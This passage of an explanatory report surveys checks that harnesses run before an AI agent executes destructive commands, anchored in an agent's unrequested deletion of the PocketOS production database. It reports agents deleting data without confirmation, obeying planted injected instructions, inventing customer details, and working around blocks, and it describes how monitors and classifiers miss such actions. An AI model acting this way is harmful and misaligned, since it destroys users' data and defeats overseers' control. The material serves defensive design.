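- **Intent:** does the action follow from a clear, specific instruction by the owner?
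- **Reversibility:** can anyone undo it? If not, verify what the owner wants.
- **Scope:** does it affect one thing or many? If many, list them and ask for confirmation.
- **Label:** does a mild word such as "cleanup" hide what the action does?
- **Coherence:** do the instructions make sense coming from this source?

The first item applies directly to PocketOS, whose agent had no instruction to delete anything. The five items don't include a check of whether the target is live or a test copy, although listing what would be affected might reveal it.

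The study was mainly about deliberate attacks on agents, but it included a baseline without any attack. Each of 12 scenarios gave the agent an opportunity to do something harmful, such as permanently deleting emails, issuing refunds or sending confidential files to an outsider. Wang and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted how often the agent went ahead without asking. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the counts worked out from the percentages:

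| Safeguard | Harmful actions without confirmation |
|---|---|
| None | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7% (10 of 60) |
| General safety principles in the agent's rules | 13.3% (8 of 60) |
| Facts about consequences in the agent's memory | 8.3% (5 of 60) |
| Checklist loaded at the start of the session | 1.7% (1 of 60) |

The checklist worked very well when the agent had it in view. When it was only available as a file, the agent didn't open it, even though the file's description named the kinds of action it was for. The drop from 16 to 10 in that condition could easily be due to chance. Pilots have the same trouble with checklists that nobody calls for, but the problem is easier to fix for an agent because the harness can load the list at the start of every session, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

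The table also suggests that specific facts may work better than general principles. The memory file included facts such as that refunds are irreversible and that permanently deleted emails bypass the trash, while the rules file had a general instruction to take extra care with anything irreversible. But the difference between five and eight failures is too small to be sure.

The study may overstate how well the checklist works, because Wang and colleagues counted any refusal, question or delay as a success. An agent that asked permission for everything would have had a perfect score, and they did not measure how often the checklist delayed legitimate requests. They also tested only one model. The checklist was less effective against deliberate attacks, especially when harmful code ran without the model reading it. The check can also miss a destructive command in a script written without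 malice if the agent runs the script without reading it.

Without a checklist, the four models in the study took the harmful action in 10 to 36.7 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted the PocketOS database, had the lowest rate. Choosing a more cautious model is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace a check.

### A second model that scores each action

A fixed checklist applies the same questions to every action. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) instead had a small second model write criteria for each action a coding agent proposed. The small model predicts what the action will do and scores it against the criteria. The harness runs the action if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the coding agent proposes alternatives, and the harness runs the one that scores best.

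Zou and colleagues trained the small model on about 30,000 actions. They had run each one to see its immediate effect, and a stronger model had scored it. They then tested several versions on 500 software repair tasks. These are some of the results with MiniMax-M2.7 as the coding agent:

| Check | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Coding agent's own model compares options at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 |
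| Small model gives a score only | 76.93% | 1.05 |
| Small model writes criteria, then gives a score | 77.20% | 1.09 |

The best version solved about nine more tasks in 500 than no check. Most of that gain came from having a score. Writing the criteria first added only 0.27 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. With a second coding agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the criteria added about one percentage point. So the evidence that a tailor-made list of criteria beats a plain score is weak.

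In the second row of the table, the coding agent's own model compared options at every step, which more than tripled the cost without solving more tasks. This recalls Swain and Guttmann's advice to give people little or no credit for checking their own work, although the experiment changed both the reviewer and the number of checks. The small model was much cheaper because, in the best version, it called for alternatives at only 3 or 4 percent of steps. The cost figures don't include running the small model itself.

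An agent that solves more tasks may still cause damage. The small model learned to favor actions that make progress, so it might favor deleting a volume to clear an obstacle. Zou and colleagues didn't test whether the score falls when an action would destroy something valuable.

### A program that inspects the command

An ordinary program can check a command without using a model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker for shell commands, the text commands that agents use to operate a computer. The checker confirms that the syntax is valid, that the program named in the command exists, and that each option appears in that program's help text. Checking a command this way typically takes less than three milliseconds.

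Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One in five was a valid command from a public collection. The rest had a deliberate fault: bad syntax, a nonexistent program, or an option the tool didn't have. The checker caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 percent of the valid ones.

All the false alarms came from the third check, which flagged real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. The first two checks never flagged a valid command, and together they caught half of the invalid ones. When Althoubi had the checker ignore one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0 percent and the checker caught just as many faults.

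Invalid commands may be rare in ordinary use, in which case a checker with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would mostly flag valid ones. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and 20 are invalid. The checker catches about 19 of the 20 but also flags 98 of the 980 valid commands, so only 19 of its 117 flags, or 16 percent, are correct.

In general, let *b* be the fraction of commands that are invalid, *r* the fraction of those that the checker catches, and *f* the fraction of valid commands it wrongly flags. The fraction of flags that are right is then

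*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In Althoubi's test *b* was 0.8, so 97.5 percent of the flags were right. With *b* at 0.02, the four versions of the checker would perform as follows:

| Version | Invalid commands caught, of 20 | Valid commands flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Ignoring the ambiguous options | 19 | 69 | 22% |
| Checking only options spelled out in full | 15 | 23 | 39% |
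| Syntax and program name only | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The figures assume that real agents produce the same mix of faults as in the test, which they may not. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 2 percent for half the flags to be right while the checker still catches 95.8 percent of faults.

A false alarm does more harm when it blocks a command than when it only warns the agent. After a warning, the agent can look up the option and try again in seconds. If the command is blocked, the agent may have no other way to do the work. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two checks, and giving a warning about doubtful options.

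A valid command can still act on the wrong target. The PocketOS request used a real program with correct syntax, and a command to delete the wrong folder can also be valid. Althoubi states that the checker doesn't judge whether the intended change is correct. Many invalid commands, by contrast, do no harm because the computer rejects them with an error message.

The same study also tested a case closer to the problem of wrong targets. Althoubi used 640 edits to 224 code files to see what happened if a file had changed slightly since the agent read it. When the text had moved by a single line, edits that gave their location by line number silently corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace simply failed if that text wasn't where it should be or appeared more than once, and the agent could try again.

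When an agent gives only a line number, the program can't check whether that line contains what the agent expects. The volume ID in the PocketOS request had the same weakness. If the request had also named the environment the agent expected, such as "staging", Railway's system could have compared the name with its records and rejected the request. Althoubi tested code edits, not deletions, so applying the result to databases is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

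### Asking a person

Some decisions need a person, and it is hard to choose which ones. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system whose developers label each type of agent action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action labelled "always", such as uploading a file, and runs any action labelled "never", such as scrolling a page, without asking. For actions labelled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a second model decides whether to ask.

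The labels save people from approving harmless actions, but how well they work depends on how broadly the developer defines each type. A general tool for sending web requests would probably belong in the middle group, because most requests only fetch information. Preventing the PocketOS deletion would then have depended on the second model detecting the danger.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Participants had it order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices at the same time. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than were strictly needed, and two thought the number was about right. Participants generally agreed about high-risk actions such as payments. Four wanted to be able to tell the agent what to do instead, not just approve or refuse.

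These opinions come from a small group and don't show how often people approve something they should have refused. But one participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the answer anyway. People who see mostly harmless requests may approve dangerous ones just as readily. If the full version of Althoubi's checker sent every flag to a person, that person would answer 117 questions per 1,000 commands, 98 of them about commands with nothing wrong. Similarly, some pilots who nearly always find the flaps set correctly stop looking at them.

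### What a check costs in finished work

A check that blocks a bad action is much more useful if the agent can then find a good one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax* with 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a retailer. In one setup, the agent acted directly. In another, the model planned each step, then a separate prompt to the same model checked the proposed action against the company's rules. If the action broke a rule, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to three times.

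Sah and colleagues counted a task as safe only if the agent finished it without breaking any rule along the way.

| Model and company | Finished, no check | Finished, with check | Finished safely, no check | Finished safely, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
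| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Agents with a check finished almost as many tasks as agents without one, but the check didn't make many of those tasks safe. The main drawback was extra computation. Agents with a check processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, partly because of the added planning step.

With GPT-OSS-20B at the retailer, the check intercepted 94 percent of the proposals that broke a rule, but a single violation that got through was enough to make a conversation unsafe. In nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative and repeated itself or stalled. After three rejections in a row, the system ran the last proposal anyway, though this happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of the conversations with a check.

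Some agents did recover. In one airline conversation, the agent tried to change a booking before confirming the customer's identity. The check rejected the change and gave the reason. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and completed the task correctly.

The most common violation was inventing information. In one retail conversation without a check, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues found that a model reading the conversation was poor at noticing invented details. They propose using a program to confirm that each identifier came from an earlier search result, but they did not test this.

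Both models in the study are small, and the stronger one finished fewer than three tasks in ten even without a check. Larger models may recover much more often after a check blocks them, so the results are better evidence of how a check can fail than of how often it would fail with a current coding agent.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *SafeCoEvo* with a check that improved as it was used. They ran the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through 1,024 tasks, many of which included deliberate attacks. On its own, the model produced an unsafe outcome in 74.7 percent of tasks and completed 22.7 percent. Adding a second model to judge risky steps cut unsafe outcomes to 28.1 percent but raised completion only to 26.8 percent. The full system also gave the agent written safety rules, revised them after every task, and retrained the second model halfway through. It cut unsafe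 outcomes to 14.0 percent and raised completion to 76.1 percent.

A check can therefore make an agent safer and more useful, at least when the agent also gets guidance on what to do instead. But this system received feedback after each task on whether the outcome had been safe. A company would seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback, since it may not discover a mistaken deletion until someone needs the file.

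## Writing the check an agent runs before a destructive command

Designers of cockpit checklists had to account for pilots who get tired, lose their place, and see the setting they expect rather than the actual one. A language model shares only some of these weaknesses, so an aviation rule is worth copying for an AI agent only if the reason for it still applies.

An agent has no eyes or hands, so the advice on typeface, touching the controls and following the panel layout doesn't apply. The rules about when to run a check, what to put on it and how to answer it need more thought.

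### An example: deleting 300 old accounts

Suppose a company asks its agent to delete the old test accounts from the live customer database, meaning those created before 2025, and adds that there should be about 300. Each account has a field called "is_test". The agent writes this command:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE is_test IS NOT FALSE
  AND created_at < '2025-01-01';
```

The mistake is easy to overlook. The company introduced the field in 2024 and never filled it in for existing customers, so it is blank on their accounts. A blank isn't "false", so the command would delete those customers along with the test accounts. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes this type of error, in which an agent picks the right tool but fills in details that the request doesn't support.

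A hurried designer might give the agent this check:

- Is the target correct? *Yes.*
- Is the command safe? *Yes.*
- Is there a backup? *Yes.*
- Did the user approve this? *Yes.*

The agent can write all four answers without looking anything up, much as the crew of Delta 1141 gave the correct reply to the flaps item while the flaps were retracted. If it wrongly believes that its filter selects only test accounts, it will also believe that the target is correct.

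### Making the command wait

Pilots need a pause point with a clear cue because they can forget to call for the checklist. Pause points work even better for agents, because the harness can block a destructive command until the check is complete, so nobody has to remember to run it.

Many harnesses don't yet do this. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined software that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools don't ask for confirmation either. One tool that deletes whole databases does ask the user, but if the application can't pass on the question, the tool goes ahead anyway, when it would be safer to refuse.

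A confirmation setting doesn't help if the agent can switch it on itself. In tests by Yao and colleagues, agents doing a harmless task read text that contained a planted instruction to delete an extra note. In one version, the deletion tool required the agent to set "confirm" to "true". Even when the planted text didn't mention this setting, the models set it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

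In the database example, the agent's own login should therefore be read-only. The harness holds a second login that can delete, and uses it only after the check passes. This is ordinary security practice, and it also helps with the hardest part of the design, deciding which commands trigger the check. A harness that searches for the word "DELETE" can miss a deletion inside a script or a web request, but the database rejects any deletion attempted with the read-only login.

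If another tool doesn't offer separate logins, it is safer to list the harmless actions and check everything else than to list every dangerous one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that works this way. The agent can read and search files without a check, and can edit files in the project folder because version control lets people review the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. If the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier evaluates what the script does.

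A wide trigger is much less of a burden when a program or model does the checking than when a person does. Yao and colleagues considered a rule under which applications would ask the user about every tool unless its maker had marked it as read-only or non-destructive. The rule would reduce the share of pairings between an application and a destructive tool that had no enforced approval from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But the share of non-destructive tools that looked destructive and prompted a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent.

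Some evidence from agents suggests that the timing of checks matters. In a preliminary test by Zou and colleagues, a coding agent solved 76.6 percent of its tasks when the harness checked only the steps that closed out a task, about 4 percent of all steps. It solved 76.0 percent when the harness checked every step, at nearly twice the cost. Checks at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit. The test measured task completion and did not measure whether the checks prevented damage.

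### Answers the agent has to look up

The rule that a pilot should reply with the value on the instrument applies most directly to agents. An agent should reply with the fresh output of a read-only command, which inspects the system without changing it. The harness can enforce this more strictly than an airline can, by running the command itself and recording the result so that the agent cannot answer from memory.

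A better check for the 300 accounts has five items:

| Item | Source of the answer | Go ahead only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which database is this? | Database and server names, read over the connection that the deletion will use | They match the database the user named |
| 2. How many rows match? | A count that uses the deletion's own filter | The count is between 250 and 350 |
| 3. What are they? | Twenty matching accounts chosen at random, and a count of matching accounts that have ever placed an order | The sample shows only test accounts, and the count of orders is zero |
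| 4. Can we restore them? | The log of the latest trial restore | It succeeded, from a backup less than a day old |
| 5. Which of the user's words authorize this? | An exact quotation from the current request | The words cover this database, these accounts and roughly this number |

In the first item, the agent identifies the server as well as the database because a test copy often has the same name as the original. Similarly, in Althoubi's tests, code edits that identified a function only by its name changed the wrong one 12.7 percent of the time because another function had the same name.

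For the second item, the harness should set the acceptable range before it runs the count. Otherwise the agent could see a surprising number and find a reason to accept it. If the user hasn't given a number, the harness can show them the count and ask whether it looks right.

The third item needs both a random sample and a count of accounts with orders because a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If three of 300 matching accounts belonged to real customers, a random sample of 20 would miss all three 81 percent of the time. The count covers every matching account, but it misses customers who have never bought anything.

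The fourth item includes a trial restore because a backup file may be damaged or incomplete. It also includes the backup's date, since PocketOS could at first restore only a three-month-old copy. The backup should be somewhere the agent can't reach with its logins.

The fifth item is the hardest to check automatically. A program can confirm that the user wrote the quoted words, but it can't easily determine whether they cover the action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own classifier, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history.

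The quotation must also come from the current request, not the agent's notes. Wang and colleagues planted a false record of routine refunds in an agent's memory, then requested "the usual refund pass", and the agent issued refunds without asking first. Across their tests with false memories or context, the agent took the harmful action 89.2 percent of the time without a safeguard and 17.5 percent of the time with their five-item checklist loaded.

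In the example, the first item passes, because this is the live customer database. The second returns 48,210, and the harness refuses the deletion. The agent can still run read-only queries, so it looks at some of the matching accounts and finds customers with a blank test field. It then writes to the user:

> My filter matches 48,210 accounts instead of about 300, because it includes older customer accounts with a blank test field. I have not deleted anything. If I select only accounts marked as tests, I get 312. Should I delete those?

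If nobody is available to answer, the deletion has to wait. If the user agrees, the new filter makes this a new command, so the harness runs all five items again. Airlines hesitate to make crews restart a long list, but five queries usually take seconds.

Nobody has tested these five items as a set. They are an inference from aviation and from deletions that agents have already caused. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) provides some support for preferring fresh answers, from tests in which agents had to move files without touching locked ones. In one test, an agent's earlier notes correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and the agent then received an announcement that the lock had changed. When the small model Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in view and in 10 of 75 without them.

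### Preparing, confirming and committing

Neither read-do nor do-confirm is enough for a deletion, which, like an engine shutdown, has to be confirmed before it happens. The agent should prepare the command, and the harness should run it only after it passes the check.

Many databases support this through transactions. A transaction groups changes that become permanent only when someone commits them, and a rollback cancels them all. After the user agrees to the 312 deletions, the harness runs:

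```sql
BEGIN;

DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE is_test IS TRUE
  AND created_at < '2025-01-01';
-- Approved: 312 rows. Database reports: 313 rows.

ROLLBACK;
```

While the user was deciding, a colleague marked another account as a test. After the DELETE, just before the commit, the database reports a second count, which doesn't match the approved one. The harness therefore rolls back, and nothing is lost. If the counts had matched, it would have sent COMMIT.

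The numbers could also match by coincidence if one account had joined the group and another had left. To rule this out, the harness can save the approved accounts' IDs and add them to the filter. It then can't delete an account the user never approved, and it still skips any that are no longer test accounts.

Programmers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use". Agents are especially prone to it because a model takes time to choose an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a web page can change between when an agent reads it and when it clicks. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied the problem in agents more generally. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), that study used 66 tasks and found that three defenses combined cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent. A count inside the transaction should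 do better on this error, because it leaves no gap between counting the rows and deleting them.

The second check should cover only the facts that decide whether the deletion is right. A live customer database changes all the time as people log in and place orders, so a rule that blocked the deletion after any change would nearly always block it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent is about to promote into use. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The agent should therefore check whether the snapshot is still valid, because a check of the version number would also block the promotion after a harmless audit note.

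The harness should ask the user before it opens the transaction, because an open transaction can block other people's work. It also can't use a transaction for everything. In MySQL, for example, dropping a table takes effect at once, even inside a transaction. Files can go to a holding folder for a few days before being deleted, and a hosting company can delay a deletion, as Railway now does. An email can't be recalled reliably, so the whole check has to happen before it is sent.

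### Keeping the list short

Pilots rush a long checklist because they are busy and bored. A model isn't under the same time pressure, so this reason for a short list largely disappears, but a longer list still costs more to run and raises more false alarms. If each item wrongly blocks a good command 1 time in 100, independently of the others, a five-item check blocks about 5 percent of good commands. A 50-item check blocks 39 percent, and developers would soon switch it off.

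When the agent writes the answers itself, each easy question also adds a risk that it will write "yes" without looking anything up. That risk is much smaller when a program gathers the answer and compares it with a limit, so a designer can add items that a program handles more freely than items that need a model's judgement.

The test for killer items still helps to choose what the agent checks. Valid syntax and permission to delete both fail the test, because the database harmlessly rejects malformed commands and enforces permissions itself. The number of matching rows passes, because a wrong filter can destroy a customer database and other safeguards may not catch the mistake.

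Wang and colleagues had good results with five items, but didn't compare them with a longer list. *Prefix Executability* (2026) also has a verifier check an agent's plan against five items before any step runs. One is whether each value in the plan comes from the request or from an earlier step, a check that would expose an invented account number. Neither paper shows that five is the best length.

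### A second checker

Two pilots can catch each other's mistakes only if each looks at the instruments. Agents also need to check separately, but two copies of one model have had the same training, so the second may still misread "is_test IS NOT FALSE" in the same way as the first.

Asking an agent to check itself works moderately well at best. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that worked through a command line. Once an agent had a complete solution, it checked the work 99.5 percent of the time, but the checks detected only 61 percent of the wrong solutions. When a check found a fault, the solution was wrong 93 percent of the time. When a check found no fault, the solution was right just 52 percent of the time. So an agent has good reason to stop when its check finds a fault, but little reason to go ahead just because the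 check found none.

Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They trained the small model only on the stronger model's part of the runs that ended well. This raised the share of tasks solved by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points across three models. The gains were 4.5 to 8.6 points larger than those from training on the stronger model's complete runs. The tasks didn't specifically test destructive commands, so this evidence is encouraging but indirect.

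A separate checker does better if the agent can't try to persuade it. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Adding them made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The deployed version blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of an agent going too far.

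This design has a drawback in the database example. The classifier would see the command and the request for about 300 deletions, but not the count of 48,210, because that is tool output. The harness should run the count itself and pass only the number to the classifier, since a number is very unlikely to carry a hidden instruction. Anthropic has since done something similar for git. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier sees the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

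An experiment in the same article shows how much two checkers' mistakes can overlap. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers refused only 6. If the mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16. If people and a model tend to miss the same commands, two copies of one model probably do so even more often, but Anthropic didn't test that.

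An ordinary program is the best second checker for the number of rows, because it compares 48,210 with 350 without judging whether the filter is right. A model is more useful for the fifth item, which requires judging what the user meant.

### Whether the written check governs the action

One objection to checklists is that a model may fill one in perfectly and then do what it was going to do anyway. There is good evidence for this. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open models 60 scenarios in which an action was possible but against the rules. They asked each model to judge the action and, separately, to choose what to do next. In 16 of the 60 scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. Mistral Small did the same in 35, and Gemma 3 in all 60. The models rated the actions without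 carrying them out.

A model can also break a rule it has just written down. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker agent whose rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded a threshold by more than 5 percentage points. The agent stated the rule correctly, estimated its chance at 42 percent against a threshold of 16.7 percent, and then called instead of raising. Of 218 such errors, 217 were on the cautious side. A designer would want an agent to err toward caution before a deletion too, but this result from poker may not carry over.

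Other experiments show that written reasoning can have a strong effect. In the file-moving task, Mouseli and Moayedi found that Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in 1.4 to 2.3 percent when it reasoned before each command.

They then took 400 saved situations for each of two models and changed only the text that came just before the command:

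| Text before the command | Attempts that broke a lock, Qwen3-8B | Attempts that broke a lock, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Meaningless dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

In the third row, the models often moved locked files even with the correct facts in front of them. The table also made them attempt more moves, so the number of broken locks didn't clearly fall. Showing an agent "48,210 rows" is therefore not enough. The check should also make it write what follows from that number, for example "48,210 is far more than 300, so stop and ask".

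An agent can act on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a nearly identical situation in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It never did so when it used its own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that agents in a simple grid world followed reasoning taken from other decisions. A false answer in a check can therefore lead an agent to make the mistake the check was meant to prevent.

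Reasoning models may be better at acting on what they know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often a model recognized that it needed a tool but didn't call it with how often it called a tool without recognizing that it needed one. The first error was more common by 42.6 percentage points in one version of Qwen3-235B and by 2.0 points in the version that reasons first. Most of these experiments used small or open models, so the current leading models may do better.

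The best reply to the objection is to keep safety from depending on the agent obeying its own check. The harness refuses any deletion whose count exceeds the limit, whatever the agent has written. It should also return the reason for the refusal. Chen and colleagues found that an outside verdict of "BLOCK" in the prompt strongly shifted all three models' preferences, so a clear refusal should make the agent less inclined to try again.

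An agent might still try to get around the limit to finish the task, for instance by deleting 350 accounts at a time, so the harness should apply the limit to the whole task rather than to each command. Anthropic's harness instructs the agent not to work around a block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to a person, or ends the run if no person is present.

### Permissions and backups

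Fixed permissions and good backups protect data better than a check in most respects, and a company should set them up first. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator can restrict a login to deleting only rows marked as tests. With that rule in place, the faulty command would have deleted the 312 test accounts and no customer accounts, even without a check.

But somebody has to foresee the task and write the rule. A rule that allows only test accounts to be deleted would block the next request, which might be to delete customers who have asked the company to forget them. Broad protections can stop a lot of legitimate work. Wang and colleagues told agents to get approval before changing the files that store their memory and identity. On average, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 percent, but the share of legitimate changes that got through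 also fell, from 100 percent to between 0.5 and 13.2 percent, depending on the model.

People also loosen permissions that get in their way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting at least some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed.

Backups limit the damage from mistakes that get past everything else, but restoring one takes time and can lose changes made since the backup. The check adds only a few seconds to both protections, and its fourth item at least makes sure that the backup works.

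### People who approve without reading

A check that often asks for approval can train people to click "yes". In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption, and because the testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own data at risk. Even so, the finding that refusals become rarer as requests accumulate fits what a designer would expect from the cockpit evidence.

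A designer should rarely ask people for approval, and should give them something specific to judge when asking. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of single permission requests. This is probably partly because people have opinions about plans, whereas most single commands are harmless. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

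In the example, the user sees one question with two numbers that obviously conflict. If the first count had been 312 and the other items had passed, the harness could have gone ahead without asking, since the user had already requested about 300 deletions. A company may still want a person to approve every deletion from a live database, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company can test those reviews by occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that does nothing and counting how many reviewers refuse it.
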